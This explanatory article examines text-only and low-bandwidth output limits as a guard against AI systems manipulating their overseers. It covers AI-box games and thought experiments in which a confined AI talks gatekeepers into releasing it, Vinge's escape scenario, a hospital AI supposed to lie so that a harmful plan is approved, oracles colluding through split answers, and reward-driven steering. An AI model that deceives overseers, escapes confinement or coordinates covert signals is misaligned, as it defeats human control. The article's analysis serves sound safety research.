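# Restricting an AI's output to low-bandwidth text as a safeguard for its overseers

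## What does it mean to restrict an AI's output channel, and what is that supposed to prevent?

Restricting the output channel is a proposed safeguard for powerful AI systems that limits how a system can communicate with the people who supervise it. Developers may allow text but no voice or video, cap the length of messages, or let the system choose only from a fixed list of answers. The idea comes from the literature on AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a channel that people control. Even a perfectly confined AI can act on the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), and a skilled one might trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more control. Advocates of a narrow channel hope it will give the AI fewer ways to manipulate its overseers.

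Suppose an AI that runs a hospital's computers proposes to move all patient records to a new system over a weekend, and one employee must approve or reject the plan. She is the overseer, the person who reads an AI's output and decides what to approve, correct, reward or release. The AI could make its case on a video call, with an animated face and a voice, and answer her doubts as she raises them. Or it could be limited to a text chat with no length limit, a single message of 50 words, or ticking one of two boxes on a form that asks, "Will any records be lost?"

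### Four things a rule can restrict

These arrangements differ in four respects, and a rule can restrict one without restricting the others. *Modality* is the form of the output: text, voice, still image, video or an animated face. *Bandwidth* is how much information the channel can carry, measured in bits per answer or per second. The *answer set* is the fixed list of outputs the AI may choose from, if there is one. *Interactivity* is whether the AI can respond to what the reader says, and for how many turns.

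Moving the hospital AI from the video call to the chat window changes its modality. It also cuts the bandwidth, because text takes far fewer bits than pictures and sound, but this removes only the AI's face and voice. The AI can still write ten thousand words, use any words it chooses and reply to every objection. Limiting it to short messages, fixed answers or a single turn requires rules beyond text-only output.

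Limiting an AI's bandwidth is easy to confuse with limiting which answers it can give, because a choice from a short list also carries few bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe both limits. The overseers can list answers that they know or strongly suspect to be safe and allow only those, or they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow anything shorter. Somebody has considered every answer on the list in advance, but a length cap allows messages that nobody has considered, so its protection is only as good as the estimate.

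If a text-only rule still allows back-and-forth chat, the AI keeps the added persuasiveness of conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Conversation shifted their views 41% to 52% more than a single static message did, depending on the model.

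### Persuasion and manipulation

The safeguard is supposed to prevent the AI from manipulating its overseer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to test them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. The hospital AI would be persuading the overseer rationally if it showed her the log of a successful trial run, but manipulating her if it invented that log.

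Sources define "persuasion" differently. Simon uses it only for honest influence and contrasts it with manipulation, while Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, and notes that harmful manipulation is hard to tell from legitimate influence. It lists manipulative content among the things that could help an AI evade oversight.

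Most experiments nevertheless measure persuasion in the broad sense. In the usual design, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, an AI argues for the statement, and the participant rates their agreement again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting shift in percentage points, relative to people who chatted about something neutral. This measures how far people's views moved, but not whether they moved for good reasons.

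Part of the explanation is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues argue that experimenters cannot defend inflicting real harm on participants to study it, so they settle for small changes of belief and behaviour. The other part is that manipulation is a process, which somebody has to judge message by message. The same researchers had a language model search conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. Under both sets of instructions, the AI changed more minds than static information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. A count of manipulative cues is therefore a poor measure of influence.

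A persuasion score has the opposite weakness, because a restriction that halves the score may have removed sound arguments along with tricks. The score does at least reflect influence through falsehood, which seems to be common. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05).

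### The causal claim

The argument for the safeguard is that a narrower channel gives an AI fewer ways to influence its overseer, that this reduces how much the AI distorts the overseer's judgements, and that less distorted judgements improve oversight. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, and no single kind of evidence covers all three.

Theoretical work, including Armstrong and O'Rourke's model of a confined question-answerer and some research in economics, mainly addresses how a channel limits influence. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) study a persuader who must use a noisy channel with a fixed number of messages. They prove an upper limit on what the persuader can gain, which depends on the channel's capacity in the information-theoretic sense. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) adds that the percentage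 gain from one more permitted message has a ceiling, which falls quickly as the number of messages grows. If that carries over to AI, removing one answer from a long list weakens the persuader very little, and removals have a large effect only when the list is already short. It may not carry over, because both papers belong to a tradition called Bayesian persuasion, in which the listener knows the persuader's strategy, updates on each message by the rules of probability, and can't be frightened or flattered.

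Experiments on people test how the channel affects what they come to believe. Some compare text with voice or video, while others use only text and vary the length and speed of the messages. One kind of result cannot replace the other, because video might persuade no better than text even if 300 words persuade far better than 50. A smaller shift in agreement with a policy statement also doesn't show that people's judgement is less distorted, since such statements seldom have an agreed right answer. To show that, an experiment needs questions with known answers.

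The claim that better judgement leads to better oversight has the least support. Hackenburg and colleagues name people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but they tested online survey participants. An overseer may have training, records to consult and a decision with consequences. She also needs information from the channel to decide well. If the hospital AI can only tick "no", she learns that it predicts no lost records but gets no reason she could check. A restriction could therefore protect her judgement from distortion and still lead her to a worse decision.

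### How much fits through the channel

Engineers measure the information a channel carries in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as yes or no. In general, a choice among $N$ equally likely answers carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so an answer chosen from a list of 1,024 carries ten bits ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

The information in English prose is harder to measure, because its letters are far from equally likely. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess a text one character at a time. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. A character adds less information the easier it is to guess, and from the pattern of guesses Shannon calculated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, with one bit now the usual round figure.

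Shannon puts the average English word at 4.5 letters. A space, plus a little for punctuation and longer words, brings that to about six characters. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments provide two example message lengths. An AI writing without limits averaged 294 words, and they set a target of 51 words for a restricted version.

$$294 \times 6 \times 1 \approx 1{,}800 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 51 \times 6 \times 1 \approx 300 \text{ bits}$$

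Shannon's bounds put the longer message anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,300 bits and the shorter one from about 180 to 400. Newer work is consistent with the round figure of one bit per character for short texts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had language models play the guessing game and got estimates within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. Their estimates kept falling as the models saw more text, out to about 10,000 characters, so one bit per character is probably too high for long documents. It can also be too low, because it describes ordinary English, and an AI that can choose its characters freely need not write ordinary English. An overseer worried about hidden codes should use the maximum for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which is 4.76 bits per character, or about 8,400 bits for the longer message.

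CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) summarises a study of speech by Coupé and colleagues. They recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading short texts aloud, then multiplied syllables per second by bits per syllable. Faster languages carried less information per syllable, and all 17 came out near 39 bits per second. That method predicts each syllable only from the one before it. In *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), Bergey and DeDeo used a language model that drew on more than half a minute of preceding talk, and got about 13 bits per second for English conversation. Shannon's guesser also had a long run of context, so 13 is the fairer figure to compare with his.

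These rates count only the words. The sound takes far more data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives 705,600 bits per second for each ear at CD quality, and 4,750 to 23,850 for intelligible telephone speech. Uncompressed high-definition video at 50 or 60 frames per second takes about 3 billion bits per second, though video calls compress this heavily.

| Channel | Approximate information |
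|---|---|
| A tick beside yes or no | 1 bit |
| One answer from a list of 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A 51-word message | 300 bits |
| A 294-word message | 1,800 bits |
| One minute of talk, words only | 800 bits (2,300 at the rate of Coupé and colleagues) |
| One minute of telephone speech, as sound | 285,000 to 1.4 million bits |
| One minute of CD-quality sound, one ear | 42 million bits |
| One minute of uncompressed high-definition video | 180 billion bits |

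A minute of raw video thus holds about a hundred million times as much data as a 294-word message. Almost none of the extra data is words, since those spoken in that minute come to roughly 800 bits, less than half of what the written message holds. When the hospital AI moves from the call to the chat window, it loses its face and voice, but it can still make every claim, promise and threat it could have spoken.

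The surplus might still influence an overseer, and bit counts can't settle whether it does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits per second while behaviour puts out about ten, which could suggest that viewers use almost none of the information in a video. Critics reply that the low figure fits deliberate thought but not the unconscious control of movement. A tone of voice might likewise sway an overseer who doesn't consciously think about it.

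A cap on the length of each message is a weak limit without a cap on the number of messages, because information adds up across turns. Six messages of 51 words carry about 1,800 bits, the same as one message of 294 words. The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study had six exchanges.

In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses how small a channel would have to be before people could trust it. He imagines people who answer small questions as parts of a larger system, and he calls any sequence of messages that makes such a person stop cooperating an "attack". With a careful and well-briefed overseer, he would feel fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ possible messages (about 27 bits) include no attack, and unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where in between attacks would begin. The lower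 number has a practical basis because testers could come close to covering that many messages. Ten people inventing a message every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a year, and he suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. No team could come close to covering the roughly $10^{90}$ possible versions of a 51-word message, which carries 300 bits.

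*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) translates Christiano's range into 10 to 38 words of typical English. At Shannon's one bit per character, the range would be about 4 to 17 words. The 51-word message is too long on either conversion, and a dozen words may already be too many. The twelve-word message "The backups passed every test. The old server will fail on Monday." contains about 70 bits at Shannon's rate, which is inside the range where Christiano is unsure. If both sentences are false, they could be enough to get the hospital's plan approved.

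## Where did the idea of a text-only channel come from, and what did the early tests show?

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrustworthy programs long before the debate about persuasive programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a firm running rented payroll software on its staff records. The program could secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

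Closing off files and messages isn't enough to stop the program from leaking data. It can hide data in the bill that its owner receives. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while an accomplice program tracks the changes in speed. Lampson used the term *covert channel* for routes like the machine's changing speed, which nobody designed to carry information. A suitable code will get a message through even if the signal is faint, though perhaps slowly. Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical because even routine calls to the operating system can leak. He proposed that the customer fix everything the program sends through these routes, including the amount of the bill, and that the operating system enforce this. A customer who finds that too expensive can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

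In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for that compromise in its criteria for evaluating secure computers. It rated a covert channel above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many terminals then ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, since closing them could slow the system for its legitimate users. The department also wanted systems to be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

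These limits make sense for large bodies of secret data. At 1 bit per second, a gigabyte of records would take about 250 years to leak, though a password would take only about a minute. But the limits would do little to protect an overseer's judgement. At the same speed, a program could deliver a 51-word message, about 300 bits at Shannon's rate, every five minutes. Ordinary speech, counting only the words, carries information at well below the rate the department called high.

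Lampson also left open the channel that matters most here, since a confined program in his sense may still send information to the customer who runs it. He saw that the program could harm the customer this way by not working as advertised, and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He noted that a cheated customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence, but an overseer whom an AI has manipulated may never find out that anything was wrong.

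### Why text, and why text might not be enough

*AI capability control*, an encyclopedia entry on Knowledge (XXG), gives one common reason in the AI boxing debate for restricting an AI's output to text. A low-bandwidth text-only interface would at least keep out emotive imagery or a hypothetical "hypnotic pattern" that works on the viewer directly. The entry treats this as a lenient option, while a stricter one would let the AI answer only narrow multiple-choice questions. The case for text was therefore modest from the start, since it addressed what images might do to a person but not what words might do.

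In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a reason to doubt that limiting the channel would be enough. He asked readers to imagine themselves shut in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thinking take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Capping the length of each message doesn't remove this advantage, because the AI can still spend as long as it likes choosing the words.

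In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion about a much stricter box, a simulated world where developers would build and study AI systems before giving them any access to the real world. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe a system to get anything out of it, and what they observe affects them. If an AI far beyond human intelligence could talk to them, it would work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Even without talking, an AI that knew enough about people could behave in ways that led its observers to let it out.

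Developers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, and a text-only rule governs only what comes out. Chalmers gives access to human texts as an example of what would let an AI model its observers' psychology. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of such text, so chatting with one is far from his ideal. He still favoured simulated worlds for early systems, which he thought people could observe for a while without handing over control, provided they avoided communicating with them. Developers could also slow the simulation's clock, as he notes in a different context, which would remove much of the speed advantage that worried Vinge.

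In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. The dangers they discuss, from feigned benevolence to blackmail, can all occur through writing. An oracle could also give answers that subtly change the world and eventually lead to its release. This could happen without the overseer feeling any pressure, so removing the AI's face and voice would not help prevent it.

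Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes the box as a set of protocols for how the AI may interact with the world. People would have to adopt them before the AI became superintelligent, because it might then be too powerful to restrain. Bostrom saw that an oracle, an AI that answers questions, could be limited to a single yes or no. He also thought that an oracle might still be useful if its goals differed from its users', according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book.

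In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom grants that limits could help in the early stages of development. But he warns that a superintelligent AI might trick its *gatekeepers*, the overseers with the power to release it, and he doesn't expect confinement to hold "even for a short time".

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He suggested that it might delay the harm from superintelligent machines while people enjoyed the benefits. Chalmers and Bostrom take a similar view, since both think a box is useful for early systems but hopeless against a superintelligence. On this view, a text channel can delay harm, and how long depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed those of the person reading.

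The pessimistic arguments depend on the premise that for almost any overseer, some sequence of messages would make that person open the box, and that a clever enough AI could find it. Reasoning alone can't establish this. Many people who heard the arguments replied that they would simply keep saying no.

### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent AI, proposed a test after repeatedly meeting people who doubted that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10. He claimed that a mind far above the human level could take over a person's mind even through a text-only terminal, and he wanted to make this believable by showing that a human could persuade a gatekeeper the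 same way.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper against Yudkowsky in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake. Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and a minimum time, so Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol, which later players used or adapted. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the whole period but may resist by any means, including being illogical or simply refusing. The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, because the gatekeeper must decide to let it out.

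Both players must also keep everything except the outcome secret, unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading how someone else had lost and concluding that they themselves would have won.

People later offered him thousands of dollars ($5,000 in one example he gives) if he could talk them into releasing him. They seemed to him more curious than confident of winning. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then played three more games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports that he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, partly because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

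Justin Corwin also played the AI, in 26 games with no time limit, according to LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place. He approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had approached him. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and then once as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game with no money at stake in which the gatekeeper released an AI player who lived in the same home.

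| Person playing the AI | Games | Did the gatekeeper release the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for $10 and $20 | 2 | Yes, both times |
| Yudkowsky, for much larger sums | 3 | Once |
| Corwin | 26 | Many times, but not always |
| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | 1 | No |
| Tuxedage, against SoundLogic | 1 | Yes |
| A housemate of the gatekeeper | 1 | Yes |

### How much the games prove

The early tests refute the claim that text alone always protects a gatekeeper, since one honest report of a release is enough and there are several. They also undercut the usual reason for confidence, which is that no persuasive argument comes to mind. One of Tuxedage's opponents had expected to win for that reason, and wrote afterwards that it was a very bad way of estimating the chances. Yudkowsky's two defeats make it less likely that he colluded with his gatekeepers, as some readers suspected. A player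 who relied on collusion would have had little reason to accept games for large sums and then lose them.

The games don't show how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample of some population, three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was also far from random. When he wrote his protocol, he played only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, and the later three gatekeepers offered money. Corwin's 26 games would be a better basis for estimating a rate, but he chose his own subjects and set no time limit.

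The size of the stakes may have affected the results. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large ones. The gatekeeper who lost for a large sum later said that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. This explanation is plausible, but five games are too few to confirm it. Even if the stakes had no effect, three wins spread at random over five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time.

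It's also unclear which version is closer to real oversight. A large bet gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse even after the AI has convinced them that releasing it would be right, and a real overseer might have no such reason. On the other hand, releasing the AI in a game has no effect on the world, and a real overseer would have far more to lose than $5,000. The gatekeeper from the third game still supported boxing after letting the AI out.

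Some of the rules make the gatekeeper's position harder than an overseer's would be. The gatekeeper plays alone and can't consult friends during the game. Asking for a week to think doesn't help, because the AI player can declare that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has supplied, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result. The woman who oversees the hospital AI could check the backup logs herself, ask a colleague or wait until the next day to decide.

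The AI side's biggest handicap is that a human plays the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI can out-persuade expert humans in text, at least with ordinary participants and on political questions, so tests with a human player may well understate what a current system could do. The human also has to think up each reply while the gatekeeper waits, whereas the prisoner in Vinge's story has years of spare time.

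Most of the transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. The AI player may have used deception or emotional pressure, or may have made a good argument about what a person in that fictional situation ought to do. The protocol frees the AI player from all the ethical limits on ordinary argument, which makes manipulation likely but doesn't prove that it decided any particular game. A gatekeeper with $10 at stake could also have given in out of boredom.

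The most serious gap in this evidence for the safeguard is that nobody in these accounts played the same game by phone or video. Without that comparison, the games can't show whether gatekeepers would have given in more often to a voice or a face. They don't test low bandwidth either. An AI player who typed 40 words a minute for half of a two-hour game would send 2,400 words, or about 14,000 bits at Shannon's rate. That is more than a hundred times the 100 bits that Christiano already considers unsafe. The AI player could also answer every objection as it came up. The rules restricted only the modality, and a rule that allowed one short message, or a choice from a fixed list, might have produced quite different results.

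### Taking away the power to release

Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the gatekeeper alone can release the AI and is fully entitled to do so. Designers of a real system needn't give anyone that power. They could require a committee to agree, a variant Yudkowsky suggested for future tests. They could give a veto to a transcript reader whose existence is hidden from the AI, which would make it hard for the AI to tailor its words to that person. Or they could provide no way to release the AI. Arrangements like these would make the games a poor guide to the risk of escape, however often lone gatekeepers fail.

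The restrictions have to work in practice as well as on paper. Yudkowsky remarks that if security is lax enough, an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone but no authority to release it. Overseers would need to know who could physically connect the machine to the outside world and whether the AI can communicate with any of them.

An AI in a box that nobody can open can still influence ordinary decisions. The hospital overseer can't release the AI, but it could persuade her to approve a migration that destroys patient records while it remains fully confined. Chalmers's point about usefulness applies here, because people who never act on an AI's answers have no reason to run it. Bostrom worried that an oracle might slant its answers to get people to serve a hidden agenda. As a partial remedy, he suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing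 people an answer only when all of them agree, which helps only if the oracles don't share an agenda.

The AI-box games deliberately exclude this kind of influence. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player hasn't won if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. He proposed a variant in which this would count as a win, with a third party reading the chat to decide whether the gatekeeper had been tricked. That variant would be closer to an overseer's daily work, where the AI asks for approval of a plan and never mentions the box.

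## Can a short list of permitted answers rule out manipulation?

A *low-bandwidth oracle* may answer only from a short list that people have judged safe in advance, so it can't choose its own words as an AI in a text chat can. The hospital AI could name one of twelve weekends for the migration, but it couldn't plead, promise or explain.

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue for this design with a simple model. They assume that the oracle cares only about maximising a numerical reward defined by its overseers, and that at least one possible output would lead to its escape. Once free, it could give itself the maximum reward. Suppose that an honest answer earns 0.8 on average, because even a brilliant forecaster is sometimes wrong, while escape guarantees a reward of 1. An oracle that can write anything will send a message that leads to escape. If the overseers allow only answers from a list $L$ that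 contains no such message, the best the oracle can do is answer well.

The early, single-author version of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) treats the problem as one of cryptography. An overseer, Alice, questions the oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every answer Alice receives. Eve needs a secret key $K$, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if she learns it. The key stands for the argument that would persuade Alice to open the box, and Eve stands for Alice after she has heard it. A channel too narrow for the key can't deliver it, so a hard question about psychology becomes an easier one about length. If the key is $k$ bits long, Alice's list of permitted answers should have far fewer than $2^k$ entries.

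### How the oracle earns its reward

Alice asks a question by supplying a list and deciding how to score the answer. In Armstrong's example, the list contains companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the coming year. If $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the final rank of the company $o$ that the oracle names, the reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

With five companies, naming the one that finishes second scores $(5-2)/(5-1) = 0.75$. Alice could also use the harsher rule $1/r(o)$, which puts more weight on finding the winner.

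| Final rank of the named company | Reward under the formula | Reward under $1/r(o)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice of rule can change the answer. For example, one company may be sure to finish second while another is equally likely to finish first or last. Under the formula, the safe company scores higher, with 0.75 against an average of 0.5 for the risky one. Under the harsher rule, the risky company averages 0.6 and the safe one scores only 0.5.

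Alice doesn't have to explain her scoring, because a skilled enough oracle could work it out. She can therefore ask about things she will recognise only when she sees them, such as which of a thousand research projects is most likely to succeed. Armstrong suggests that she fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle if she judges that its choice did better. No limit on length can fix one weakness in this scheme. The oracle is rewarded for picking a project that Alice will *judge* successful, so it may pick one that produces impressive reports and little else, even though it can't argue for its choice.

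The reward must also be *episodic*. It must arrive before the episode ends (after a year, in the standard example), and the oracle's goals must not depend on anything after that. Otherwise the oracle could give a poor answer now to pass on part of the key, then pass on the rest in later answers. Armstrong accepts that if this condition fails entirely, the design offers no safety.

A slight failure is less serious, because Alice can penalize dishonest answers. Naming the runner-up instead of the winner lowers the oracle's reward by 0.25 with five companies, but by only 0.001 with 1,001. Under this formula, a longer list gives the oracle more answers to signal with and also reduces the penalty for each signal. Armstrong advises shortening the list and asking questions with one clear best answer.

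### Predictions that come true because someone made them

If investors trust the oracle, they will buy shares in whichever company it names, and the purchases may push that company to the top. The oracle would then be deciding the result rather than forecasting it. Armstrong's safeguard is to ask only questions that are *top-answer-preserving*, which means that the answer with the highest expected reward is the same whether or not anyone hears it:

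$$\arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid \text{no answer}] \;=\; \arg\max_{o \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid \text{the oracle answers } o]$$

He trained a small neural network on a question that breaks this rule. The network had to pick the most profitable of 14 companies, drawn at random from 26 named A to Z. Average profits were 23 for A, 22 for B, 21 for C and so on. In one version of the task, being named by the network raised a company's profit by 10 if it was A, C, E or any second company after them, and lowered it by 10 otherwise.

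Suppose the 14 include B and C but not A. B would earn the most if the network gave no answer. Naming B cuts B's profit to about 12, well below C's 21, so that answer is wrong. The network is right if it names C, because doing so lifts C's profit to about 31. The reward therefore teaches the network to name C, which makes C the winner. The network had a single layer of 128 artificial neurons and certainly had no plan to manipulate anyone. This steering comes from the question and the reward, so it can occur in a system that has no goal of escaping.

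In the extreme case, any company the oracle names will finish first. All five answers then earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. The short list does limit the damage, since it allows only five outcomes. Alice is safe if she would accept any of them, which is a stricter test than whether the five names are harmless to read.

### Two safe answers can make an unsafe pair

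Many useful questions have more possible answers than a safe list can hold. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer, and two oracles that can each give five bits. The answers can be arranged in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, so Alice asks one oracle for the row and the other for the column. If the shortest dangerous message takes eight bits, neither oracle can send it alone. But together they can send any of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ messages, and one of those may be dangerous. Alice can't find out whether the pairs are safe by checking each of the 32 permitted answers on its own.

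The oracles don't need to communicate to exploit this. Armstrong explains why in an early version, where a prize is behind one of a hundred doors and the key is six bits long. One oracle gives the first digit of the door number and the other gives the second. A choice among ten digits can encode three bits of the key. The second oracle will supply the last three bits if the first has already supplied the others, and the first can predict that it will. Alice needs both digits to open a door, and she can't reward either oracle until she does. By then Eve has the whole key, and both oracles receive the maximum reward.

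Alice can prevent this by checking the first answer, and rewarding the oracle for it, before she asks for the second. Suppose that ten doors each lead to ten more, and a sign behind the correct first door shows that she chose correctly. The first oracle's episode ends at the sign. It can't deliver the key with a single digit and gains nothing from anything that happens later, so it does best to be honest. The second oracle starts with no part of the key in place, so it can't deliver the key alone either.

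The method works only for questions whose parts people can check separately. If one of the hospital's 1,024 servers is faulty, and they stand in 32 racks of 32, staff could ask which rack contains the faulty server, test that rack, and only then ask which server it is. They couldn't do this with the two halves of a forgotten password, because neither half works without the other.

### Removing the motive instead of the means

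A low-bandwidth oracle may have a strong incentive to manipulate Alice, but its short list of permitted answers doesn't give it the means. The *counterfactual oracle*, the other design in the same paper, could manipulate her but has no incentive to, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Before each question, the overseers set up an unlikely random event, say with a 1% chance, that erases the answer before anyone sees it. If the erasure happens, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true result and scores the oracle against it. If not, the oracle gets zero at once, its episode ends, and Alice reads the answer. With $I_E$ equal to 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward for predicting a quantity $F$ with the answer $o$ can be

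$$R = I_E \times \left(-(F - o)^2\right)$$

Because the score is based on squared error, the AI does best by honestly reporting the loss it expects. Suppose the migration has a 90% chance of losing no records and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, for an expected loss of 100. If the erasure happens, answering 100 scores $-90{,}000$ on average, answering 0 scores $-100{,}000$, and an alarmist answer of 500 scores $-250{,}000$. Frightening the overseer can't improve any of these scores, because the answer is scored only if it is erased before she sees it.

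This works without a length limit, and the oracle can answer many questions at once. But its answer describes a world in which nobody read it. When Armstrong simulated companies whose profits rose with the published forecast, one that would have earned 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. More training never brought the oracle's error on public forecasts below a certain level. A warning can still be useful, since the overseer wants to know what will happen if she ignores it. But if the erasure happens, she must wait for the result instead of asking again, or the oracle would be predicting a world in which she had read its second answer.

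Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles also fail differently. In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong invited suggestions for questions to ask either kind. One entrant proposed having a counterfactual oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum. A commenter replied that this would be extremely dangerous if the oracle had any ulterior motive, because it could write whatever it liked. A low-bandwidth oracle with such a motive could only choose from its list of permitted answers.

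Another commenter found a flaw that affects even an honest counterfactual oracle. In the world where the erasure happens, a hostile AI might come to power and write the text that the oracle is predicting. The oracle would then pass on a message designed to manipulate its readers. If several oracles look ahead over overlapping periods, such a message could travel back from one to the next. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong awarded a prize for finding this "bucket chain" flaw. The same commenter saw a milder version in low-bandwidth oracles. If one option on the list would lead people to stop a hostile AI that would otherwise give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different option.

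Overseers could combine the designs by asking a counterfactual oracle to choose from a short list of permitted answers. If one safeguard failed, the other would still protect them, but they would have to accept the drawbacks of both.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) also addresses the AI's motive. Its agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text of limited length on a screen, with no list of permitted answers, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent chooses its actions only to increase reward within the episode. Those rewards are fixed by the time the operator could carry out a plan in the outside world, so the agent gains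 nothing from power outside the room.

However, the agent has to learn this, and it might learn something else. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, "my reward is what the operator gives" and "my reward is what this memory cell contains" fit its experience equally well. An agent that believed the latter might try to trick the operator into having the cell altered later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells cut the weight about a thousandfold. The researchers assume that an accurate model needs more memory if it links rewards to events outside the room than if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. On that assumption, they prove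 that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches one as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The result in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) holds only "eventually", and the paper has only informal arguments for the period before that. The evidence for the memory assumption is also slight: in ten simulated control tasks, successful agents generally used larger neural networks for tasks with more variables. Cohen and his colleagues call their own agent "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world, and offer it as theory that might guide a practical design.

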